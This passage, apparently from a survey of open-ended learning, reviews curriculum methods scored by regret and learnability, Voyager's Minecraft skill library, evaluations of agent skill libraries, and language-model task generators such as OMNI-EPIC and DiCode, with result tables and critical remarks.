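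They conclude that the estimates track success rate instead of regret. For MaxMC, this would mean that the score rises as regret falls, because a high success rate on a solvable level means low regret. A slight correlation is weak support for such a strong claim. The levels that the methods stored for training are more convincing evidence. The averages below cover the whole of training, with three runs per method. Sampling for Learnability (SFL) is the alternative that Rutherford and colleagues propose.

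| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| All random levels that SFL sampled | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Levels that SFL selected | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

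The students of PLR and ACCEL could already solve most of the levels in their stores, and those levels scored hardly higher on learnability than SFL's unselected random levels.

SFL selects levels directly by their learnability score. In the navigation experiments, it samples 5,000 random levels, runs the current student on each, keeps the 100 with the highest $p(1-p)$ for training, and repeats this every 50 updates. To compare the methods, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found each student's worst ones, and reran the student on those so that a few unlucky attempts would not distort the result. The students performed about equally well with a single robot when averaged over all 10,000 levels, but the SFL student did clearly better than the others when each was tested on its own worst levels.

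The experiments also included a student trained with exact regret, which can be computed in this setting as $1-p$ if the teacher uses only solvable levels. This student matched SFL, which suggests that regret itself is a sound basis for a curriculum and that the estimates of it were the problem. When the teacher could also choose unsolvable levels and still scored them by $1-p$, the student did poorly because the teacher kept choosing the unsolvable ones.

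### Better estimates and added novelty

Mead and colleagues kept the idea of regret and built a better estimate, which they call maximised negative advantage (MNA). It uses the highest value the student predicts at any point in an attempt. Suppose the student expects a reward of 0.3 at the start of a maze, comes within sight of the goal and expects 0.8, and then takes a wrong turn. If its predictions are accurate, a reward of about 0.8 was within reach from the start, so the regret is at least 0.5. In symbols, for an environment without randomness,

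$$\text{Regret} \geq V^{\max}(s_0) - V(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $V^{\max}(s_0)$ is that highest value, including any reward collected on the way. The working version averages such gaps over the whole attempt. It also gives a score of 0 to any level the student has never solved, because an overoptimistic student would otherwise make impossible levels look promising.

They trained students with several combinations of method and score and tested them on hand-designed levels. The results below are mean solve rates over eight runs. In Sokoban, the third test, the student must push boxes onto marked squares. In DEGen, a new method by Mead and colleagues, a learned teacher fills in each part of a level only when the student first sees it. The teacher can then receive reward for individual parts of a level, which makes it easier to learn which of its choices mattered.

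| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes that need the key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

In the mazes that need the key, PLR with MaxMC did worse than random levels, and with PVL its solve rate was only 0.03, so a poor difficulty score can do harm. MNA raised PLR's rate to 0.84. But in Sokoban, ACCEL's solve rate with MNA was less than half its rate with MaxMC. Mead and colleagues suggest that the proportion of hard levels explains the difference. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the rest are difficult, so a score that favors the hardest levels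 helps less. SFL's rate of 0.02 probably has a similar cause, since SFL selects from random levels and needs some that the student can occasionally solve.

In larger mazes of 21 by 21 squares, PLR and ACCEL with the new estimate fell to 0.43 and 0.31, while DEGen reached 0.80. Random generation rarely produces a large maze in which the key matters. A learned teacher can target such mazes, but it takes about four times as long to train.

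Monette and colleagues found that the best score depends on the environment. On ordinary mazes, where they could compute regret exactly, their method with regret did far better on the worst levels than any other method, including those that used learnability. On XLand-Minigrid, a grid world modelled on XLand's system of rules and goals, their method improved considerably on earlier ones, but only when it used learnability. They also extended learnability beyond pass-or-fail tasks. The extended score multiplies the spread of the student's results on a level by a bell curve that peaks for levels with an average result, which keeps levels with erratic but very poor results from ranking highly. They also proved that a version of their algorithm with a fixed, finite set of levels converges to a locally optimal student. The proof covers regret but not learnability, and the version they ran departs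 from some of its assumptions.

Teoh and colleagues added a measure of novelty to the regret estimate. Their method, CENIE, fits a statistical model to the situations the student has recently met and the actions it took in them. A level scores as novel if what the student sees and does there is improbable under that model. The chance of replaying a level is a weighted average of two probabilities, one based on novelty and one on estimated regret. Like Enhanced POET, CENIE judges a level by what happens when an agent tries it, not by the level's parameters.

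In a 51-by-51 maze, much larger than any in training, PLR succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts without the novelty measure and close to 50% with it, while ACCEL gained almost nothing. In the walker world that POET had used, the measure raised the share of possible situations and actions that the student encountered from 43.4% to 55.3% for PLR and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL. These figures are rough because Teoh and colleagues flattened the data onto a two-dimensional map and counted the occupied squares. The change in the curriculum is more telling, since ACCEL on its own mostly replayed easy and moderate terrains, while ACCEL with the measure gradually included more challenging ones and scored higher on most test courses. But the measure shares a weakness with the earliest curiosity rewards, because a level full of random static would always look improbable, and the regret estimate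 has to correct for that.

### Limits that a better score leaves in place

A good difficulty score helps a lot when people have filled a space with varied tasks. In the mazes with keys, ACCEL with the new estimate reached a solve rate of 0.90, compared with 0.52 for random levels, although nobody had sorted the mazes by difficulty or marked the impossible ones.

But a success rate omits much of what a teacher needs to know. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a group of agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft. The agents used an effective strategy to gain a clear advantage in numbers, then appeared to panic and lost to the last remaining enemy. Their win rate was 0%, so $p(1-p)$ was also 0, and a teacher using that score would have had no reason to continue with the task. A model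 that can interpret video was given a recording and chose to continue with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. The researchers picked this single example as an illustration, but it shows that agents can fail every attempt and still be close to success. POET's graded scores for partial progress can help reveal such cases, if partial progress really leads towards winning.

A task can have the highest learnability score even when the student can learn nothing more from it. Suppose two levels look identical to the student, each with two doors and one chance to choose. The goal is behind the left door in one level and the right door in the other. A student that picks at random succeeds half the time on both, and practice can't raise its average, so both levels keep the maximum learnability of 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues limit their score to environments without randomness, but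 that doesn't exclude this case, because the uncertainty comes from what the student can't see.

The scores also don't measure how useful a skill is. A maze that teaches a student to use keys gets the same learnability score as a maze with one awkward corner if the student solves each in half its attempts. To address this problem, Clune suggested favouring tasks on which experienced agents learn faster than beginners. A novelty measure helps only in part, because it registers differences between mazes whether or not they matter.

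A better score also can't extend the space of tasks. A teacher could discover which mazes made the key necessary, but people had put keys and doors into the environment. In XLand 2, DeepMind supplied the worlds, the possible games and the rewards that define success, and used a formula to select AdA's tasks from them. If AdA mastered everything it could in that space, its success rate would be close to 1 on those tasks and 0 on the rest, and the learnability score would be close to zero everywhere. A more accurate score would not help then, because the next useful task would have to come from outside the 25 billion tasks.

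## Voyager: a language model that sets tasks and stores skills in Minecraft

Unlike the formula that picked AdA's tasks, a language model can propose a task that no designer put on a list. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, asks GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, what to do next, and GPT-4 answers in words. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, describe the agent, which they built at NVIDIA and four universities. (This is Guanzhi Wang; Rui Wang led the work on POET.)

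Minecraft suits the purpose because it has no fixed goal or storyline. Players explore computer-generated landscapes, gather materials and make things from them. But they have to make some tools before others. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds.

Voyager stores whatever it learns as programs in a skill library and can retrieve them for later tasks. It trains no neural network, so GPT-4's weights stay the same throughout.

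### One pass through the loop

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. It receives a text description of the agent's situation, including its inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, health and position, along with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds answers to questions about the game. GPT-4 reasons about the agent's progress and returns one short task.

2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt contains functions for basic actions, such as mining a block, and five programs from the library that look relevant.

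3. The program runs in the game. If it fails, GPT-4 gets the game's messages ("I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks") and any errors from the code interpreter, for example that no item called "acacia axe" exists.

4. A separate GPT-4 call judges the result. It compares the task with the agent's new state, decides whether the task is done and, if not, writes a critique for the next attempt. After four unsuccessful rounds Voyager records a failure and asks for a different task.

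5. Working code enters the library. GPT-3.5 describes the program in a few sentences, and an embedding model converts the description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new task, Voyager embeds a rough plan together with feedback from the game and retrieves the five programs with the closest lists. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time.

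### A wooden pickaxe, from proposal to reuse

This example of a task is pieced together from examples in the paper's prompts. Suppose the agent has six spruce planks, four sticks and a crafting table, and GPT-4 proposes making a wooden pickaxe. The first program runs but makes nothing. The judging call finds no pickaxe in the inventory and the materials still there, so it reports a failure and suggests using three planks and two sticks at the crafting table. GPT-4 revises the code, a pickaxe appears in the inventory, and the judging call accepts the result. Voyager then saves the program as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

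Later, GPT-4 proposes mining cobblestone. The program for this task, `mineCobblestone`, first checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe. If there is none, it calls `craftWoodenPickaxe`, so GPT-4 does not have to work out again how to make one. The program then equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. A later program that needs cobblestone can call `mineCobblestone`. Other programs in the paper also reuse earlier ones. The program that smelts iron calls one for making a furnace, and the program that catches fish calls one for making a rod.

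Some skills in the library are less general. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write generic, reusable functions, but the published samples include `smeltFiveRawIron` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`, which have their quantities built in. The second also assumes the agent already has an iron pickaxe.

### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 prompting iterations, meaning rounds of code generation. It obtained an average of 63 different items per run, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the three methods they compared it with. AutoGPT is a popular program that splits a large goal into subgoals. According to the paper's item lists, Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 items in its three runs, and AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25. The other two methods, ReAct and Reflexion, never collected more than five. The researchers had to adapt all three methods to work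 in Minecraft. Their version of AutoGPT counted a subgoal as done whenever the code ran without an error, so a version with stricter checks might have come closer to Voyager's results.

Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but diamond tools in only one, after 102 iterations. AutoGPT also made iron tools in every run, but took 135 iterations on average, compared with Voyager's 21. A version of Voyager without the skill library took 29 iterations to make iron tools and never made diamond ones. A difference of one run in three is very weak evidence that the library mattered. The exploration curves are better evidence, because the curve for the version without the library levelled off in the later part of the run.

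The largest drop came from replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one. The researchers picked each target at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, and the agent found 93% fewer items. An agent with an empty inventory that is asked for a diamond will use up its four rounds without getting one. The result confirms that order matters in Minecraft, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's order is especially good. A hand-designed curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, but the comparison was hardly fair, because the curriculum consisted of ten steps towards a single diamond and the researchers scored it by the number of different items found.

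Without the judging call, Voyager found 73% fewer items. The size of this effect also depends on what replaced the call. With no check for success, the agent spent four rounds on every task, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations. Some of the loss therefore comes from wasted rounds, and some presumably comes from moving on after undetected failures.

To test whether the skills carried over, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals. The table shows the average number of iterations over the successful attempts, with the number of successes out of three in brackets.

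| Task | Voyager with its library | Voyager without a library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | none (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

AutoGPT without the library solved none of the four tasks within the limit of 50 iterations. Voyager's programs helped it somewhat, so they are of some use outside the system that wrote them. But Voyager without a library still solved three of the tasks every time and the fourth twice. The library mainly saved time, cutting the iterations needed by between about a fifth and a half, or 43 in total over the four tasks. If the library took one full run of 160 iterations to build, Voyager would have to solve about fifteen such tasks to save that many, not counting any other benefit of the exploration.

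### How much of this was self-direction?

Voyager wrote its own sequence of goals, which neither POET's walkers nor AdA could do, but its designers set the overall aim. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that its ultimate goal was to discover as many diverse things as possible and become the best Minecraft player in the world. They also asked for tasks that were "novel and interesting" and not too hard, and recommended looking for rare resources and better equipment. Wang and colleagues describe this as a form of novelty search in the prompt. The resemblance is loose, because GPT-4 judges what would be new from a list of past tasks rather than by measuring distances.

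GPT-4's estimate of difficulty is also informal. The learnability score $p(1-p)$ requires many attempts at a task to estimate the success rate $p$. GPT-4 usually guesses whether the agent is ready before any attempt, based on the inventory and the record of earlier successes. It can do this because it learned Minecraft's mechanics from its training data, which also allowed the researchers to leave out the game's wiki. When Voyager moves from wood to stone to iron, it follows a route that human players worked out and wrote about. Its discoveries are new within the run, but they draw on what the model had already learned, so they are weak evidence of what the same loop would do in a world nobody has described.

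This knowledge occasionally misled GPT-4 into telling the agent to craft a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. Both are reasonable guesses for someone who knows that iron swords exist and that copper is a metal. An agent choosing from a designer's list of tasks could not have made this mistake, so the error is also a sign of how much freedom GPT-4 had. Voyager's only way of handling such goals was to fail at them and move on.

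The programming interface automates much of the moving, gathering and fighting. With one function, the agent finds a named block within 32 blocks, walks to it and collects it. With another, it attacks a named creature and picks up what it drops. Voyager has no vision and receives the names of its surroundings as text. If it dies, it comes back to life nearby with its inventory intact. The researchers therefore chose not to compare it with agents that play from screen images with a keyboard and mouse.

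The method of checking also narrowed the goals. The judging call receives the inventory and a few other facts, so it can verify that the agent has a pickaxe but not that it has built a decent house. For this reason the prompt instructs GPT-4 to avoid all building, placing, planting and trading tasks, which excluded a large part of what human players do in Minecraft from the autonomous runs. Voyager did build a house and a portal when people looked at the structures and criticised them, or broke the work into steps. Even within the permitted tasks the judging call made mistakes, such as not accepting spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

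Voyager most clearly shows the ability to change course. It drops a task after four failed rounds, records the failure and can return to the task once it has better tools. The researchers set a limit of 160 iterations, and the complete system was still finding items at that point, so it is unknown how long it could have continued.

### Studies that found almost no reuse

The comparison of Voyager with and without its library measures speed, not how often new programs call old ones, and a system with a library can improve for reasons other than reuse. Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined this possibility in *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), a study of two systems that solve mathematics problems and whose reported accuracy was higher with a library. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas, small intermediate theorems, in the formal proof language Isabelle, and TroVE saves Python functions.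 Both hardly ever reused what they had saved. Further experiments suggested that the gains came mainly from correcting failed attempts and from sampling several answers and choosing the most common one.

In a second study in 2025, the same researchers looked more closely at LEGO-Prover. They found no evidence that it directly reused its lemmas, and its advantage over plain prompting disappeared when both had the same amount of computation. This objection applies less to Voyager, because on the four unseen tasks the version without a library had the same feedback, judging call and 50-iteration limit as the full system, and was still slower.

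Skill libraries have since become a standard part of commercial agents. An "agent skill" is now usually a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, that the agent can consult while it works. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted about two million of them in public and partner collections. They also tested whether skills help on tasks from several professional fields, using a program to check the result of each task. An agent attempted every task without skills and with skills that people had selected. In a third condition, the model wrote down the procedures it thought it would need before attempting the task.

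In the later version of the paper, which has 87 tasks, self-written skills lowered the success rate by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 percentage points on the three combinations of model and harness tested with them. The curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same three. In the first version, from February 2026, self-written skills lowered the success rate by an average of only 1.3 points over 84 tasks and five combinations, ranging from a gain of 1.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to a loss of 5.6 for GPT-5.2. The tasks and models changed between versions, so the larger drop in the later one does not mean that agents got worse at writing skills.

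Li and colleagues inspected records of the February runs and found that models often wrote advice too vague to be useful, such as to process the data with a particular software package, without explaining how. In specialised fields such as manufacturing, they often didn't notice that they needed special knowledge. The later version adds that poor content may not explain the whole loss, because the agent also has to find the skill it wrote, and writing a skill may interfere with solving the task.

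The benefit of the curated skills should be interpreted cautiously too. The most effective ones contained details the agent could not have guessed, including file formats that the checking program required. The large gap between curated and self-written skills therefore partly reflects access to information, some of which an agent might acquire itself if it could try the task and see what went wrong. In February, reviewers also ran candidate tasks with and without skills to confirm that each gave a meaningful signal, which may have favoured tasks where the skills helped.

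### SEAR: skills from programs that worked

In *SEAR* (October 2026), Xinyi Wang of Luma AI, with Li and colleagues, tested agents that had this opportunity. In most of the experiments, a language model writes a Python program to control a simulated robot arm, watches it fail and revises it. The model has an hour for each task, or two hours in the hardest set. SEAR then saves code and written notes from the best program in a library for the next task. At the end, a separate judge runs the finished program from ten starting positions that the agent never saw. As a control, the same models do the same tasks for the same time, but start each one with an empty library.

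Some models often reused skills. In the first half of RoboLab, the hardest set, three runs with Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different skills 660 times in total. One skill, for pinching a bowl by its rim, began as a solution for a bowl wider than the gripper, and 66 later programs imported it. About half of Opus's RoboLab programs used skills from earlier tasks in a different simulator, as did two fifths of Kimi-k3's. The other three models hardly ever did this. Opus ended with over 300 skills per run, but a finished program imported a median of five.

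The scores show less consistent gains than the reuse counts might suggest. These are average success rates on RoboLab, as percentages.

| Model | Without a library | With its own library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash (first 58 of 105 tasks) | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 18.3 | 20.3 |

Across all five sets of tasks, libraries helped most where a model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without one. The average gain was 12 points in that range, 3 points below it and 0.9 above it. Models that almost always failed produced few skills worth saving, while there was little room to improve when a model already succeeded almost every time. The pattern resembles that of the learnability score, which is used to choose new tasks, but here it describes how useful old skills are.

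Repeated runs of the same model vary a good deal, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the gains exceeded this noise. They took 276 model-task pairs in which two runs without a library had both failed completely. A third run without a library had some success in 22.5% of these pairs, compared with 32.5% for a run with a library. This effect is smaller than the jump for Kimi-k3 but harder to dismiss as luck.

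The researchers found that GPT-5.6-sol did worse with its own library because it had saved mostly recipes for locating particular objects, and it kept adjusting old thresholds after they had failed in a new scene. It could use good skills but was poor at deciding what to save. With Opus's library instead, its score rose to 60.6%. The help didn't have to come from a stronger model, since Kimi-k3's library raised the score to 55.7% and Kimi-k3 on its own scores well below GPT-5.6-sol. Kimi-k3 had saved general routines for grasping, such as lining up the gripper with an object.

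### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference between SkillsBench and SEAR is when the agent writes the skill. In SkillsBench, the agent writes it before trying anything, so the skill can contain only knowledge the model would have had anyway while solving the task. Writing it may also commit the agent to a bad plan. In SEAR, as in Voyager, the skill comes from a program that has run, so it can include things the model learned by acting, for example that a bowl does not fit in the gripper. SkillsBench also used each self-written skill only on the task the model wrote it for. The experiment is good evidence that models write poor instructions in advance, but it does not measure reuse across tasks.

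However, testing skills before storing them doesn't ensure that they will be reused. LEGO-Prover saved only lemmas that Isabelle had verified, but almost never reused them. The small overlap between its tasks probably explains much of this. Competition problems in mathematics seldom need the same lemma twice, whereas almost every task for a robot arm involves grasping something, and many Minecraft recipes start with wood. The newer models in SEAR may also be better at reuse, but the comparison can't separate the effect of their ability from that of the tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's loss suggests that a capable model alone does not guarantee a useful library.

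In both Voyager and SEAR, people arranged this overlap by designing the game or choosing the tasks. SEAR also includes a condition closer to self-direction, in which the agent practises without instructions or a judge. It explores the scenes with an inherited library, sets its own practice tasks and builds its own test of success. It sees the real instruction only afterwards, then writes a final program. In this condition, Opus scored between 23.6% and 36.9% on RoboLab, depending on the inherited library, compared with 68.0% when it could practise each stated task with feedback from the judge. Much of that gap may reflect the lack of practice on the stated task.

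The agent learned something general from the goals it set itself. The researchers saved one run's all-purpose program at four points and tested each version on the same 44 tasks. The success rate rose from 15.5% to 31.6% overall, and from 5.8% to 22.5% in scenes the run had never explored. In those scenes, the last version succeeded 52% of the time on tasks that needed only routines it had already made work somewhere, but 1% of the time on tasks that needed a routine it had never made work, such as taking an object out of a container.

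Another Opus run went wrong because its own test of success was faulty. In its first session, the agent wrote a program to check whether an object had reached its destination and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. In the three that had failed, the object hadn't moved, so the calibration included no case of an object moving to the wrong place. The program later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Since a reported success ended the attempt, the robot usually stopped without trying another grasp. The agent saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited it. The run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Voyager's judging call could also be wrong, but it read an inventory that the game kept accurate, and Voyager's designers had ruled out most of the goals that couldn't be checked from that inventory.

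## OMNI-EPIC, SIMA 2 and Picbreeder: language models that choose what comes next

Voyager prompted GPT-4 for novel and interesting tasks and relied on the model's interpretation of those words. Later experiments tested how reliable that interpretation is.

### New, learnable and pointless

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that open-ended learning needs a judgment of interestingness, using the example of an agent that could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a curriculum that selects only for novelty and suitable difficulty could keep choosing more of them, and a large enough world has an endless supply of such pointless tasks.

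Researchers have tried rewarding agents with many different formulas for interestingness, but the search usually finds behaviour that scores well without being interesting. If the formula rewards difference from earlier behaviour, for example, the agent produces endless trivial differences. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had earlier proposed novelty search, which rewards difference.

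OMNI asks a language model instead. People constantly write about what they find fascinating or dull, so a model trained on their text should have absorbed some of that judgment without anyone having to define it. In OMNI's first version, the model filters a fixed list of tasks. The chance of training on task $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = m_i\,\bigl|\tilde p_i^{\,\text{recent}} - \tilde p_i^{\,\text{gradual}}\bigr| .$$

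The first factor, $m_i$, is 1 if the language model labels the task interesting and 0.001 if it labels it boring. The second factor is learning progress, the absolute difference between the agent's recent success rate and a slower-moving average, after an adjustment that gives more weight to changes at low success rates. Because the difference is absolute, the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. Suppose the agent is improving quickly at collecting seven pieces of wood, with a learning progress of 0.2, and slowly at making a pickaxe, with 0.05. If the model labels only the pickaxe interesting, the weights are 0.0002 and 0.05, and the agent practises the pickaxe 250 times as often.

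Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They treated 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, numerical repeats such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. The results are medians of ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

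| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned (of 105 possible ones) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success rate on the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 0.03 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 0.42 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgment | 82 | 14 | 0.56 |

The agent with the filter also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. An agent that can reliably collect wood presumably needs little extra practice to collect seven pieces. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, GPT-4's filter raised the number of tasks learned from four to eight.

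GPT-3's choices worked almost as well as a perfect filter that used the researchers' own labels. But this was an easy test of taste, because the researchers had decided that repetition was boring and had given GPT-3 examples of how to choose. The filter also helped in two further versions, where the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same task in different words. These results show that a language model can recognise tasks that add little new, but they provide little evidence about whether it can pick the more promising of two new tasks.

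### Tasks written as code

Zhang and colleagues also let GPT-4 invent tasks for a simulated kitchen. It suggested slicing the potato when told that an agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato. But the kitchen stayed the same. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction by having a language model write the surroundings too, as a program for the PyBullet physics simulator. POET's terrain generator could only produce ground for a walker to cross, whereas OMNI-EPIC can produce a bridge, a ball game or a building to search. The agent is a simulated robot shaped like R2D2 from *Star Wars*. It can drive forwards and backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing.

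An OMNI-EPIC run starts with three short task descriptions written by people. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* (2024) gives the examples of kicking a ball through posts, crossing a bridge and climbing stairs. OMNI-EPIC then repeats six steps.

1. It picks a task from its archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones the robot failed. Faldor and colleagues chose similar tasks over different ones so that new tasks would build on old ones.
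2. A language model reads these examples and describes a new task that should be interesting and within the robot's reach.
3. A language model turns the description into Python code. The code builds the scene, moves any moving parts, gives rewards during training, decides when an attempt ends and checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to correct it.
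4. A language model compares the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. The first model saw only a small part of the archive and could have repeated something unknowingly.
5. The robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning. It starts from a network that has already learned the most similar solved task.
6. The success check runs. A solved task goes into the archive. A failed one goes back for changes, such as a simpler scene or a different reward, and enters the archive as a failure if the robot still can't learn it after several rounds.

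One of the starting tasks was to cross a bridge with gaps, and the first new task was to cross a bridge with moving segments. After the robot had learned both, the model combined them into a bridge with both features. The robot learned this too, starting from the network it had trained on the moving segments. Failures also influenced later tasks. When the robot couldn't learn to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks didn't involve pushing. After it failed an obstacle course, the next course had fewer obstacles.

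The reward and the success check are separate pieces of code because the reward guides training and the check tests the result. To teach running, the reward might favour speed and a natural rhythm of the joints, while the check tests only whether the robot has gone far enough. The robot never trains on the check, so it has less opportunity to learn to exploit it. However, a language model writes both, so both can contain the same mistake about what the task requires. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether the robot had succeeded, and the automatic check matched their judgments 72.7% of the time, so a curriculum that builds on earlier successes will sometimes build on a task the robot never learned.

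### How varied the tasks were

To see how far the ideas would spread, the researchers generated tasks without training the robot and assumed that it solved every one. They stopped after about 200 tasks because of the cost of computing. The tasks came to include moving platforms, levers, deliveries and rescues, none of which were in the starting descriptions. Jeff Clune, a senior author, told Science News that his favourite was clearing dishes from tables in a crowded restaurant.

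The runs with real training were much shorter. In the run the paper illustrates, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge of interest rejected only one task. The archive was so small that new tasks had little to repeat, so the run hardly tested that judge.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one that neither asked for interesting tasks nor filtered for them. To measure diversity, they converted each task's description and code into a list of numbers, projected the lists onto a two-dimensional map and counted how many squares of a 50-by-50 grid contained a task. The full system filled significantly more squares than either reduced version (p < 0.05, three runs per version). With so few runs, however, an exact form of the test couldn't give a p-value below 0.05 even if every run of the full system beat every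 run of the reduced versions. It is plausible that the full system produces more diverse tasks, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

The second measure extends ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of environments that are new and eventually solved. A task counts only if a language model also rates it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. Over five runs of each version, the full system scored significantly higher, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. But the measure partly favours the full system by design, because a language model's judgment of interest both guides that system's search and scores the results, which puts the version without that guidance at a disadvantage.

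Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Science News that such systems aren't truly open-ended, because a model trained on human data and then frozen limits what they can invent. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a model with a fixed training set eventually stops surprising an observer. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive can carry the model beyond its training data, which would fall under the exception that Hughes and colleagues allow. Faldor's team searched online for the generated environments and didn't find them, but they can't rule out that the training data contained similar ones. Julian Togelius of New York University called language models "super normie" but thought their mediocrity might help them produce tasks that are new without being too new.

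OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks and a separate network for each solved task. Like POET's walkers, these networks are specialists, and the paper gives no evidence that any of them became more generally capable.

### Training worlds for a goal that people chose

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes DiCode, a system that uses generated environments to train a single agent for Craftax, a Minecraft-like game with fighting, crafting and dungeons. DiCode mostly doesn't have to judge what is interesting, because people have chosen the game and a training world is worthwhile if it helps the agent play it better.

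DiCode keeps an archive of training worlds. To make a new one, it picks a parent world in which the agent succeeds at least half the time and whose offspring, if any, are all still too hard for the agent. It favours candidates with a high learnability score. An open-weight language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the parent's description and the agent's success rates, describes a variation and writes the code. The model can change what the agent starts with, its surroundings, some of the game's rules and the goal. In one early world, the agent had plenty of equipment and ready-built workstations and had to make iron armour. Once the agent was good at this, the model wrote a version without the workstations and most of the resources. Later worlds added more enemies or required the agent to reach the second dungeon floor.

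The agent spends a fifth of its training in the real game and the rest in generated worlds. Craftax rewards simple things such as eating, and agents collected those rewards and ignored the generated worlds' new goals. The language model then couldn't distinguish worlds that were too hard from worlds where the agent was ignoring the goal. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, equal to at least twice the agent's latest average score in the real game.

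After two billion steps of play, the agent scored an average of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen game worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. It made iron armour in 47% of games (15% for the best alternative) and reached the second dungeon floor in 32% (9%). It defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games and gnome archers in 11%, which no other agent managed. The comparison counts game steps but not the computation used by the language model.

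The best alternative was ordinary training with no curriculum. Prioritised level replay and Sampling for Learnability, which had performed well in mazes and robot navigation, did no better here. They could only choose among random layouts, and no layout gives a beginner the equipment to survive deeper in the dungeon, so even a good difficulty score didn't help.

Mitsides and colleagues also removed parts of DiCode one at a time.

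| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent worlds picked at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Model gets no information about the agent or a parent world | 41.12 |

The generated worlds were useless when the model had no information about the agent. It could generate plausible training worlds for Craftax, but not identify the one this agent needed. Setting goals in an unchanged world produced less than a fifth of the total gain, so most of the gain came from building easier routes to goals the agent could not yet reach. Choosing parents at random lowered the average by only two points, but success against the gnomes fell below 1%.

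The language model also can't invent mechanics that the game's engine doesn't support, and people have to write a new programming interface for each game.

### One Gemini sets the task, another marks it

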